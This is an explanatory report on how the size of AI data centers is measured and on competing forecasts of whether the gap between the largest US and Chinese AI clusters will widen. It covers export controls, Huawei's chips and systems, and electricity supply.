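# Forecasts of a widening US–China gap in the largest AI clusters

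## What an AI cluster is and how its size is estimated

Companies train and run AI models in data centers filled with specialized chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that between 2019 and early 2025 the computing performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, while their power needs and hardware costs doubled about once a year. The United States held about 75% of the total performance in the dataset, and China held 15%. From late 2024 American companies were planning sites that need a gigawatt of electricity, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, and analysts disagreed about whether China's largest sites would fall far behind or keep up. The figures in that dispute often measure different things, so the forecasts are hard to interpret without first defining the terms.

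### Sites, clusters and training runs

An AI data center, or site, is a building or group of nearby buildings that houses chips specialized for AI and has one owner or operator. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a public database of these sites, counts buildings as nearby if they are less than 10 km apart, as a rule of thumb. The buildings need not share a network. A cluster is a set of AI chips networked so they can work on one job, and a site may hold one cluster or many. A training run, the computation that produces one AI model, may use part of a site, a whole site or several sites.

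Definitions of a cluster vary. An older Epoch AI dataset uses the word for any large group of AI chips on a continuous campus, whether or not fast links connect them (Epoch AI, *GPU Clusters Documentation*, 2025). A headline about the world's largest cluster may therefore refer to a campus whose chips have never worked together on a single job.

Developers want large sites mainly because training runs keep growing. The computation used to train leading models increases about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Elon Musk's company xAI trained its model Grok 4 on hardware equal to about 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the most widespread AI chip of 2024. At the same pace, a run two years later would need the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s, or fewer if companies let each run last longer. Developers can split a run between sites, which makes it easier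 to use spare power in different places, but the links between sites add points of failure, and one big site may cost less to build than several small ones. In late 2025 Epoch AI expected single-site training to remain the norm for two more years, though without much confidence.

Large sites also run finished models for users, which is called inference. TechNode (2026) reported, for example, that the Chinese developer DeepSeek intends to use the Huawei chips at its planned data center in Inner Mongolia for inference and has no current plans to train models on them. A company can also spread inference over many sites.

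### The US export controls

Since October 2022, US rules have restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the first version set thresholds for arithmetic performance and for the bandwidth between chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which roughly matched the arithmetic performance of its A100 and H100 but had slower links between chips. The US barred both in October 2023. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the arithmetic performance of the H200 it sold elsewhere, and Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million before sales stopped in April 2025. Selling Nvidia's most capable chips in China was still illegal in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. Huawei's Ascend family is one of the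 main domestic alternatives. Chinese companies have also used smuggled chips and rented capacity abroad. Parekh's newsletter commentary *AI* (2026) describes how the US government acted against both practices in November 2026.

### Three measures of size

The simplest measure of a site's size is its number of chips. Companies like to announce this number, but it doesn't reflect how good the chips are, and it can be ambiguous. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 processors, so an order of 50,000 GB200s could mean 50,000 processors or 100,000. In Epoch AI's experience, people in the industry usually mean the smaller figure.

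IT power is the electrical capacity, in megawatts (MW), available to the computing hardware, excluding cooling. Total facility power is typically about 1.3 times higher, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), so a site with one gigawatt of facility power has about 770 MW for its computers. Comparing one site's facility power with another's IT power therefore overstates the relative size of the first.

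The H100-equivalent (H100e) measures computing capacity directly. It is a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of one Nvidia H100, which is 1.979 × 10¹⁵. As far as Epoch AI knows, most leading training runs use 8-bit numbers. Nvidia normally quotes speeds "with sparsity", a mode that skips some of the arithmetic and doubles the figure, so analysts have to halve it. Some studies, including that of Pilz and colleagues, use 16-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 is half as fast, so readers have to double their raw figures for H100 systems before comparing them with 8-bit ones.

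The three measures can give quite different sizes for the same hardware. An Nvidia B200 performs at about 2.5 H100e and a Huawei Ascend 910C at about 0.76, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). A site with 100,000 B200s therefore has about 250,000 H100e, more than three times the roughly 76,000 H100e of a site with 100,000 Ascend 910Cs. The 910C and the older, weaker 910B together fill most of the large Chinese sites that analysts have examined.

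Power and computing capacity can also rank sites differently, because chips differ in how much computing they deliver per megawatt. Epoch AI puts Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, at 1,037 MW and 818,000 H100e, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW and 1,019,000 H100e. Abilene has about a quarter more computing capacity, even though New Carlisle has about a quarter more power. Growth rates also depend on the measure. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for a single site has doubled every ten months in IT power and every seven months in H100e since mid-2024.

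H100e is the best of the three measures for questions about training, but it leaves out memory and software. ChinaTalk points out that the H20 counts for only 0.15 H100e, yet its large memory bandwidth arguably makes it better than an H100 at inference. H100e also describes a theoretical peak, so a site's figure is best read as an upper limit on the computing power it delivers. There is more doubt about whether Chinese chips deliver their rated performance.

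### From satellite image to computing capacity

Companies rarely publish enough information to work out the size of a site, so Epoch AI estimates it from several kinds of evidence. It starts with company announcements, news reports, commercial databases and social media. Sometimes these identify only the county. After press reports of Amazon data centers in Mississippi, for example, the researchers searched satellite images of Madison County for freshly cleared land and recognized buildings like those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Unlike a warehouse or factory, an AI data center has cooling units around it or on its roof, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. In China the substation is often inside its own building, with only the cables visible.

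A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Air alone cannot remove that much heat, so liquid absorbs it from the chips and passes it to water. The water carries the heat either to cooling towers, where some of the water evaporates, or to air-cooled chillers with rows of fans. Both are large and have to be outdoors.

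On images with a resolution of 30 cm per pixel or finer, analysts can identify the type of unit, count the units and their fans, and measure the fans. A statistical model, which Epoch AI built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, then gives the heat that one unit can reject. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a computer comes out as heat, so heat rejection can stand in for power:

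IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. At one building of Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, the images show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model gives 210.5 MW of cooling capacity. The water flow stated in the building's permit converts to about 212 MW. The method can produce large errors if the analyst misidentifies the type of equipment. Epoch AI once applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers.

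The next step is to infer which chips fill the racks. Where a company has disclosed their type and number, Epoch AI multiplies the number by the power that each chip's server needs, which gives a more reliable figure for IT power than the cooling does. Usually there is no such disclosure. The researchers then look at which chips the owner was buying at the time and assume about three months between sale and use (Cottier and Bye allow four for Huawei). For a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025, for instance, they assume B200s. The number of chips is then:

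Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × overhead for servers and networking)

For an Nvidia GB200 rack, the combined overhead factor is about 1.74. A site with 100 MW of IT power could therefore run about 57,000 chips that use 1,000 watts each. If each chip is worth 2.5 H100e, the site has about 144,000 H100e.

Epoch AI checks the result against any other available evidence. Local permits for generators and gas turbines are especially useful in the United States. For the Abilene site, six sources gave figures between 139 and 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

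### How far to trust the estimates

Estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). A site listed at 200 MW could easily have 150 MW or 270 MW. Estimates of computing capacity are less certain because errors about the chips add to errors in the power. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100e, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Errors also compound when one site's estimate is divided by another's. If Epoch AI overstates the power of an American site by a factor of 1.4 and understates that of a Chinese site by the same factor, the ratio of American to Chinese power will be almost twice its true value.

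In early December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's operating AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Most of the sites in the database are American. A site normally has to reach about 100 MW of IT power when complete to qualify, but Epoch AI accepts smaller ones outside the United States to reduce the imbalance, so counts of sites by country are not directly comparable. The threshold does not affect a comparison of the largest sites, which are well above it. A very large Chinese site would affect that comparison if nobody had found it, or if its cooling were not visible from above, as with Amazon's standard buildings. Permits are also harder for researchers to obtain in many countries than in the United States, and without them the researchers can say less about what a site will become.

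### Announced, planned, built and operating capacity

Much of the dispute about the gap comes from comparing one country's announced capacity with the other's operating capacity. Announced capacity is the figure a company, official or press report gives, whether or not any building exists. Planned capacity is what a project already under construction should hold when complete; Epoch AI lists it only if the project has a significant chance of being finished. Built capacity has its walls, cooling and generators in place. Operating capacity has powered chips that can work today.

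Announced and actual capacity can differ widely, even at a well-known site. In January 2026 Musk stated that Colossus 2, xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee, had reached one gigawatt, but Tom's Hardware reported that Epoch AI's satellite images showed only about 350 MW of cooling. The site had passed a gigawatt by late 2026, with 1,246 MW of IT power in Epoch AI's database, so the announcement's main error was its timing. DeepSeek's proposed cluster of 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia is still a reported plan, and its schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make, according to TechNode.

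Completion dates for buildings under construction also slip. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would be fully operational by September 2027, but a year later it had moved completion to the second quarter of 2028.

A finished building may also stand idle for months. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reports that one building there was structurally complete in February 2025 except for several cooling towers. By March 2026 the towers were in place, but they emitted no water vapor and a crane still hung over the roof. Epoch AI counted the building as operating once images from May 2026 showed cars parked in front and the blurred, colored traces of turning fans. SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyzes the chip industry, has noted that data centers in the United States also have a lag between the day they are ready and the day their chips run. Operating capacity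 is still an upper limit on use, since a site's average power consumption is typically 60–80% of its capacity.

### The gap ratio and the time lag

The gap ratio is the computing capacity of the largest US site divided by that of the largest site in China on the same date. Both figures should describe operating capacity in H100e. According to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, one of China's largest sites, run by the company VNET in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, had about 123,000 H100e and 221 MW of IT power at the end of October 2026. The latest figures for Colossus 2 are 1,475,000 H100e and 1,246 MW, which gives a ratio of about 12 in computing capacity but less than 6 in power. The dates do not match exactly, and a difference of a few weeks can shift the ratio noticeably because Colossus 2 was growing fast. Epoch AI's ranking of early November had put it at only 946 MW.

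The time lag is the time between the US record reaching a given size and the largest Chinese site reaching it. In Epoch AI's dated series, the US record reached 100,000 H100e in early September 2024, a few weeks after xAI launched its first Colossus site. If a Chinese site had first reached 100,000 H100e in March 2026, the lag at that size would be 18 months.

If the record US cluster size doubles every *T* months, a gap ratio of *R* corresponds to a time lag of *T* × log₂ *R* months. With a doubling time of seven months, a ratio of 8 is three doublings, or 21 months. When US growth speeds up, the ratio rises even if Chinese sites trail by the same number of months, so whether a forecast of a widening gap proves right can depend on which measure is used.

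## The forecast that US sites would pull far ahead

The case for a widening gap begins with the fact that American companies could buy the best AI chips in large quantities and Chinese companies could not. Kevin Xu made an early forecast of this kind in his newsletter post *The US-China AI Gap Widens in 2026*, published on October 14, 2024. Its subtitle links the forecast to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that followed the H100. Xu saw Blackwell as shifting the "chip war" to a "cloud war". The title doesn't say how much the gap would widen, so any widening during 2026 would make it correct.

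Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), which accompanies the *AI 2027* scenario of very fast AI progress, started from the spending that American companies had announced for 2025, including $80 billion at Microsoft, $75 billion at Google and $100 billion at Amazon. Dean estimated how much of this would go to AI servers and how much computing capacity it would buy. The result was about 2.4 million H100e for Microsoft, 2.2 million each for Amazon and Google, 1.6 million for Meta and 1.3 million for xAI, or nearly ten million in a single year.

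Chinese companies had no comparable supply. Many of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips contain silicon from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which also makes Nvidia's chips. TSMC had produced about three million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, for a Chinese company acting as a proxy for Huawei. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim estimated that these dies gave China the equivalent of about one million H100s. By Dean's figures, Microsoft alone would add more than twice that amount in a year.

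Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, doubted that smuggling could make up the difference. He argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from late January 2025, that smugglers can hide a billion dollars of trade but would struggle to hide ten billion or a hundred billion, and that a million chips are physically hard to move in secret. A country might therefore evade the controls well enough to fill a cluster of the 2024 size but not one of the 2026 size.

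A wider gap was also a goal of American policy. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a two-part strategy in which export controls restrict China's supply of computing power while industrial policy and partnerships expand the American supply. Amodei and several other forecasters campaigned for tighter controls, and their predictions often depend on the government enforcing them.

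### Predictions about the largest clusters

Amodei made the most direct prediction about clusters, in a footnote. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. xAI's Colossus cluster had two to three times as many, and Amodei expected export controls to make this gap "grow greatly on the next generation of clusters". Those clusters would use Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which gives the forecast a rough deadline of 2026, but Amodei did not say how large the gap would become.

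The starting gap of two or three times is also unreliable. It compares everything DeepSeek owned with a single American cluster, and it counts chips without adjusting for their performance. DeepSeek reportedly had a mixture of H100s, H800s and H20s, and an H20 is worth only 0.15 H100e. The gap in computing capacity was therefore already larger, and measuring later growth from the chip count exaggerates how much the gap grew.

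The main text of the essay gives a firmer date but concerns companies instead of sites. Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. He wrote that several American companies would "definitely" have that many chips by then. If China could get them too, both countries would have powerful AI in a "bipolar" world; otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a time. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that whether DeepSeek stayed near the frontier depended on getting chips at a much larger scale than before. Fortune (2026) reported his prediction, from a later essay, that clusters of about 2027 would be able to run millions of copies of an AI at superhuman speed. That prediction concerns absolute size and includes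 no figure for China.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, of April 2025, has the most detailed numbers for a single system. Pilz and colleagues assembled a dataset of about 500 systems and looked at the 57 that had ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they first began operating. Among these leaders, the number of chips grew 1.6-fold a year and the performance of each chip also grew 1.6-fold, which together made performance grow about 2.5-fold. The researchers then took Colossus, the leader in March 2025, and extended its figures, including power and cost, at their historical rates:

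| Date | Capacity (H100e) | AI chips | Power | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 (Colossus) | 200,000 | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7 billion |
| June 2026 | 500,000 | 300,000 | 600 MW | $14 billion |
| June 2027 | 1 million | 500,000 | 1 GW | $25 billion |
| June 2028 | 3 million | 800,000 | 2 GW | $50 billion |
| June 2029 | 8 million | 1.3 million | 5 GW | $100 billion |
| June 2030 | 20 million | 2 million | 9 GW | $200 billion |

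The capacity column gives each system's 16-bit performance divided by that of an H100, so its figures don't need to be doubled for comparison with 8-bit figures. Company-owned systems had grown faster than the rest, at 2.7-fold a year, and using that rate would give higher numbers. Record capacity has grown faster than the table projected, doubling every seven months according to Epoch AI.

Pilz and colleagues thought electricity was the most likely obstacle. Chip production and investment could probably support a cluster of two million chips in 2030, they thought, but no existing industrial facility used as much as the 9 GW it would need. Companies that could not find that much power in one place might split their training runs between several sites. If they did, the largest American cluster could stop growing while American companies kept adding capacity elsewhere. The gap ratio would then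 stop growing even as the gap in national capacity widened.

The extrapolation covers only the American half of the gap ratio. Pilz and colleagues concluded that the United States would probably keep its lead over China in AI supercomputers for at least another six years, because American companies dominate cloud computing and AI development and the US controls key steps in the chip supply chain. But the lead could last that long and still shrink. The ratio would grow only if the largest Chinese system grew by less than 2.5-fold a year. If that system doubled every year, for example, the ratio would roughly triple in five years. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, matching the American rate, the ratio would stay the same.

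China's share of total performance in the dataset rose from about 20% at the start of 2019 to about 40% by early 2022, then fell to 15% by March 2025, when the United States had 75%. Pilz and colleagues were unsure whether the peak was real, since their data captured only 10–20% of the world's capacity and one large system could shift the shares. The size of the American lead also depends on the precision at which performance is measured. The shares use 16-bit performance, which puts the United States at 5 times China's total. When the researchers rated each chip at the lowest precision it supports, they got 850,000 H100e for the United States and 110,000 for China, a ratio of almost 8.

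### Predictions about national capacity

In a commentary that ChinaTalk first published on April 29, 2025, Heim explained why a country can be far behind in total capacity and still build a competitive model. Heim compared AI chips to production lines. A manufacturer with few lines can still make one flagship product, but cannot make many products or sell them widely. Similarly, China could reserve enough chips for a few important training runs, but the shortage limited how many companies could work at the frontier and how many users they could serve. Heim put the American advantage in total capacity at roughly tenfold, although the shares in the accompanying chart, 77% and 12%, give a ratio closer to six.

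Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025, but added that export controls "may eventually bite harder" if training clusters kept growing. To match a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s, China might need 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, which would use more energy and be harder to run as one machine. Heim did not say when the controls might have this effect or how large China's biggest cluster would be. The reasoning implies that the controls reduce China's total capacity immediately but limit its largest cluster only when that cluster needs a substantial part of the country's chips.

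Also in April 2025, Dean forecast that the world's stock of AI computing capacity would grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of December 2027. The forecast was based on chips improving 1.35-fold a year for a given area of silicon and the total area of chips produced growing 1.65-fold a year. Dean expected the scarcest inputs to be high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory and processor. Capacity for both would double each year, but more difficult manufacturing would cancel part of the gain.

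China's share of the total would stay at about 12%, as smuggling and domestic production roughly kept up with worldwide growth, so its capacity would also grow about tenfold. Dean expected a much bigger change in how each country used its chips. The leading American AI company would go from 5–10% to 15–20% of the world's capacity. Chinese work on general-purpose AI would go from 2–3% to 12%, most of it in one national effort. The leading American company would then have less than twice the capacity of its Chinese rival.

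*Why America Wins*, a follow-up post by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, defends this forecast against readers who thought it underestimated China. The group estimated that the US had 75% of advanced chips and China 15% in 2024, and expected both shares to stay about the same through 2027. It also estimated that Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and that sanctions made their computing about 60% more expensive. By these figures, American companies were buying about 6.4 times as much capacity as Chinese ones. That is only a little above the existing 5-to-1 ratio of chip shares, so the ratio would rise slowly if at all.

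Despite its title, the post forecasts a stable national gap, not a widening one. Its authors expected America to win because they thought a fivefold advantage would be enough in 2027 and 2028, the years they considered crucial. They made assumptions they described as favorable to China, namely that the controls would be poorly enforced and that the Chinese government would quickly pool most of the country's chips while American chips remained scattered among companies. Making any of these assumptions less favorable to China would widen the American lead. The authors were less confident about the 2030s, when Chinese factories might produce advanced chips in quantity and China's energy supply would matter more.

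### Predictions about chips

A third group of forecasts concerns the quality and number of chips that each country's companies can make. The earliest, *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), published on July 26, was cautious. It acknowledged that Chinese chips had been catching up. The best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018, and three times as fast by 2025. But Huawei reportedly made only 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China that year. Less than half of the chips made by SMIC, the Chinese chipmaker on which Huawei depends, reportedly worked, compared with 90% at TSMC.

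Huawei's software was the other obstacle. Developers described it as unstable and poorly documented, and most preferred Nvidia for training. In Epoch AI's data, more than 90% of the 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware. Blablová and Rahman predicted that China would remain at least one hardware generation behind for the next few years, and at a substantial disadvantage in scaling AI for at least the rest of the decade. They made no forecast about sites, but they observed that the supply of Ascend chips was divided among many developers, which made it harder to put enough of them in one place for a leading training run.

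In December 2025 Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, predicted in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the difference would grow. He compared the product plans that Nvidia and Huawei had published that year. Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and under those plans the ratio would rise to seventeen by the second half of 2027. Huawei's new chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, would have less processing power than its earlier 910C.

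McGuire then multiplied performance by production. The better-known result uses production figures that are deliberately generous to Huawei: 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Over the same years, Nvidia's output rises from 4.5 million chips to 6.75 million and then to about 10 million. On these assumptions, Huawei produces 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. McGuire's middle case assumes half as many Huawei chips, which matches the high end of published estimates. In that case, Huawei produces less than 3% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 1% in 2027.

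Huawei's decline in this calculation comes entirely from chip quality. In the generous case, its chip count rises from about 18% of Nvidia's to about 40%, but its share of computing power falls by more than half because Nvidia's chips improve so much. The forecast therefore depends heavily on Nvidia shipping new generations of chips on schedule. McGuire assumed that each generation would make up 20% of Nvidia's production in its first year and 80% in its second.

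In the Institute for Progress (IFP) report *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, Adamson, Khan and colleagues estimated in October 2025 that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026 if the US government banned all chip exports to China and nobody smuggled any. Sales of the B30A, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia had designed for China, would cut the advantage to less than fourfold. In the most aggressive export scenario, China would obtain slightly more new computing power than the United States.

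IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, published on December 7, 2025, repeated the exercise for the H200, whose export the US government approved the next day. It forecast that without exports or smuggling, the American advantage in capacity produced during 2026 would be between 21-fold and 49-fold. Unlimited H200 sales would reduce it to between 1.2-fold and 6.7-fold, depending on Chinese demand and on the arithmetic that developers use. The higher figure in each range assumes that American companies make full use of 4-bit arithmetic, at which the newest Blackwell chips are three times as fast as at 8 bits. Huawei's chips and Nvidia's Hoppers cannot do 4-bit arithmetic, so this assumption can more than double the forecast gap. Only the lower figure is relevant in H100e, which counts 8-bit operations.

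By 2026 it was common to describe the US lead as already widening. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published on May 14, stated that the compute gap "appears to be widening" and that people might look back on 2026 as a "breakaway opportunity" for American AI. It relied on McGuire's estimate for 2026 and 2027 and on a study that projected an elevenfold American advantage if the US government tightened its restrictions. The paper therefore does not independently support McGuire's numbers, and Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese developers, has a commercial interest in the policy it recommends. Epoch AI's 2026 report on Huawei similarly concluded that the gap in chips will not close this decade, even if Huawei keeps to its plans and Chinese memory makers meet their targets. Huawei hopes to gain ground by stacking layers of logic, but its first AI chip with this design is due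 in 2030, two years after Nvidia's.

### From a country's chips to its largest site

Only Amodei's footnote directly predicts a wider gap between leading clusters, and only Pilz and colleagues give a series of sizes for the largest cluster. The other forecasts are about countries or chips.

| Forecast | Date | What it predicts | Prediction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu | October 2024 | US–China AI gap | Wider | 2026 |
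| Amodei | January 2025 | Gap between leading clusters | Much wider than 2–3 times | Next chip generation |
| Pilz and colleagues | April 2025 | World's largest cluster | 1 million H100e, then 20 million | June 2027, June 2030 |
| RAND | April 2025 | Effect of controls on China | Greater as clusters grow | None |
| Dean | April 2025 | China's share of world capacity | Steady at about 12% | December 2027 |
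| AI Futures Project | 2025 | National ratio | Steady at about 5 | 2027 |
| Blablová and Rahman | July 2025 | Chinese AI hardware | At least one generation behind | Next few years |
| Adamson and colleagues | October 2025 | Ratio of new national capacity, no exports | 31 | 2026 |
| IFP | December 2025 | Ratio of new national capacity, no exports | 21–49 | 2026 |
| McGuire | December 2025 | Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's | From 5% to 2% | 2027 |

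A forecast of national capacity implies a forecast of the largest sites only with an assumption about concentration, meaning the share of a country's capacity that stands at its largest site:

Gap ratio = ratio of national capacities × (US concentration ÷ Chinese concentration)

The figures for early 2025 show how much depends on the second factor. If the world had 10 million H100e, as Dean estimated, and the AI Futures Project's shares are right, the United States had 7.5 million and China 1.5 million. Colossus, with 200,000, had just under 3% of the American total. A Chinese site with the same share of the Chinese total would have had 40,000 H100e, making the gap ratio 5, the same as the national ratio. To match Colossus, China would have needed 13% of its capacity at one site, a high concentration but one that a government or a large company could conceivably arrange.

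China's chips could become either more or less concentrated in its largest sites. If many Chinese developers compete for scarce chips, as Blablová and Rahman described, each gets too few for a giant site and the gap ratio exceeds the national ratio. If the shortage instead leads China to pool its chips, the gap ratio falls below the national ratio. A 2026 estimate by ChinaTalk slightly supports the second possibility. It put China's total at up to 2.8 million H100e and its dedicated training cluster at about 128,000, or nearly 5% of the total. But ChinaTalk inferred the cluster's size from the amount of training that Chinese developers were thought to do, rather than observing it at any one site.

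In the *AI 2027* scenario, China pools all its new chips during 2026 in one data center, which comes to hold 10% of the world's AI computing capacity. On Dean's forecast of 40 million H100e worldwide at the end of that year, the site would have about 4 million. Pilz and colleagues' extrapolation puts the world's largest system at only 1 million in June 2027. The world's largest site would then be in China, although the United States would still have five times as much total capacity as China.

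In a warning about exports, McGuire explicitly converted a supply of chips into the size of a site. If China imported three million H200s in 2026 and Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance shared them equally, each would have 750,000. A company that put its whole share in one data center would have a site almost three times as powerful as Colossus was in December 2025. The same calculation can be done for domestic chips. In McGuire's middle case, Huawei makes a million chips in 2026, half of them 910Cs and half the weaker 950s, which together equal less than 760,000 H100e. A site with a quarter of them would have less than 190,000 H100e, and the extrapolated US record of 1 million H100e in mid-2027 would be more than five times as large. If all the chips went to one site, the ratio could be as low as 1.3. In both cases, Nvidia would be producing more than 30 times as much computing power as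 Huawei.

Forecasts of output need a further adjustment, because annual production changes the total stock only gradually. Suppose the United States starts a year with five times China's capacity and doubles its own capacity by the end, while China adds one twenty-fifth as much as the United States does. The national ratio then rises from 5 to about 8, well below the production ratio of 25. The ratio between the two countries' largest new sites may be closer to 25, because owners fill these sites mostly with recent chips.

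The output of Nvidia and Huawei is also an imperfect measure of the capacity that the United States and China add. Nvidia sells chips worldwide, and Google and Amazon also design their own, so Nvidia's output can be higher or lower than the capacity added in the United States. Chinese companies use imported and smuggled Nvidia chips as well as Huawei's, and could fill a large site with chips that McGuire's percentages leave out.

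## The forecast that China would keep pace

People who expected China to keep up generally accepted that its chips were worse, but argued that enough of them could match a smaller number of stronger chips, because a site's capacity is the number of chips multiplied by the performance of each. For this to work, China would need links fast enough to make the extra chips useful, electricity to run them, buildings to house them and factories to make them. By spring 2025 it had a plausible way to meet each of these needs except chip supply.

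### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

AI chips in a large cluster are connected in two ways. Very fast links join a small group of chips, known as a scale-up domain, so they can share memory and divide up a single calculation. A slower network connects these groups. In Nvidia's NVL72 systems, each group is a rack of 72 chips joined by copper links. According to Epoch AI, each chip can send 900 gigabytes a second to the rest of the rack but only 100 gigabytes a second beyond it.

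Huawei launched a much larger group in March 2025, which its cloud business offers as CloudMatrix 384. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) described the design for SemiAnalysis in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. The system has 384 Ascend 910C chips in twelve racks of 32, and four more racks in the middle hold switches that connect every chip to every other. Copper cannot carry such fast signals across 16 racks, so Huawei used optical links, with 6,912 transceivers (18 per chip) to convert electrical signals into light and back. SemiAnalysis describes the system as entirely optical, while Epoch AI describes copper within racks and optics between them. Nvidia had announced a similar system of 256 H100s in 2022 but never put it into production, because all the transceivers made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

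Each 910C is about a third as fast as a chip in Nvidia's GB200 rack, but CloudMatrix has 5.3 times as many chips, so it is about 1.7 times as fast overall. Its total is 300 petaflops with 16-bit numbers, against 180 for Nvidia's rack (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second). It also has 3.6 times as much memory and 2.1 times as much memory bandwidth, but it uses 4.1 times as much power, or about 2.5 times as much per operation. Patel and colleagues concluded that Huawei was a generation behind in chips but arguably a generation ahead in the systems that join them.

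A single CloudMatrix has only about 290 H100e, so matching the first Colossus, with 200,000 H100e, would take nearly 700 systems connected by an ordinary network. The design shows that Huawei can make 384 weak chips work closely together, but not that it can run hundreds of thousands on one job. According to *Ascend 910*, a technical reference page, a system costs $8.2 million, and Huawei had deployed over 300 by September 2025 and over 1,000 a year later. A thousand systems hold up to 384,000 chips, but the first 300 systems went to more than 20 customers.

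### Electricity and construction

The extra power consumption would be a serious handicap in the United States. Patel and colleagues thought it mattered much less in China, which they described as having "No Power Constraints, just Silicon Constraints". Since 2011 China had added generating capacity equal to that of the entire American grid. A country with spare electricity can accept inefficient chips and use power for optical links to connect more of them.

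China has kept its lead in electricity. Tian and Wen (2026), in *China’s electricity advantage in the AI race*, report that it generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States. The Chinese government plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity between 2026 and 2030, an average of 300 gigawatts a year. Two-thirds of the new capacity is to come from renewable sources, which often run below their rated capacity. But even if the new plants produced only a fifth of their rated output on average, each year's additions would supply 60 gigawatts. The 9-gigawatt cluster that Pilz and colleagues projected for 2030 would need 15% of that.

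American companies, meanwhile, have to wait for the grid. The International Energy Agency estimates that building a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies, and that waiting times for critical grid components have doubled in three years. OpenAI has warned of an "electron gap" with China, and Elon Musk expects China's electricity supply to help it one day "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing power. Both have an interest in faster approval of American power projects. As Tian and Wen report it, Musk's prediction includes no date and no figure for the largest site.

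According to the energy argument, power shortages could hold back the largest American sites, while cheap, plentiful power could let the largest Chinese sites run more chips. Shortages had not stopped Colossus 2 from passing 1.2 gigawatts of IT power by late 2026, and extra power helps Chinese sites only if they can get the chips. Fast construction has a similar limitation, since a nearly finished building can stand idle for more than a year, as Huawei's did at Horinger.

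China's plentiful electricity also doesn't guarantee unlimited power at one campus. According to China Economic Net's summary (2026) of a September 2026 press roundtable, most Chinese data centers use the national grid, and Liao Heng, chief scientist at Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon, called 200,000 chips a relatively conservative number given how the grid delivers power to a single campus. His remark suggests that local power delivery affects how large Huawei makes its clusters, although he did not give a maximum.

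### Nesov's calculation

In 2025 Vladimir Nesov, an online commentator on AI forecasting, worked out how large a system China could build if it put its best domestic chips in one place. Nesov started from 2.1 million dies that TSMC had made for the 910C. This agrees with SemiAnalysis's estimate that Huawei obtained 2.9 million dies in total, enough for 800,000 910Bs with one die each and 1.05 million 910Cs with two. The calculation has three steps:

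2.1 million dies ÷ 2 dies per chip ≈ 1.1 million chips

1.1 million chips × 0.8 petaflops ≈ 880,000 petaflops

880,000 petaflops ÷ 2.5 petaflops per GB200 chip ≈ 350,000 GB200 chips

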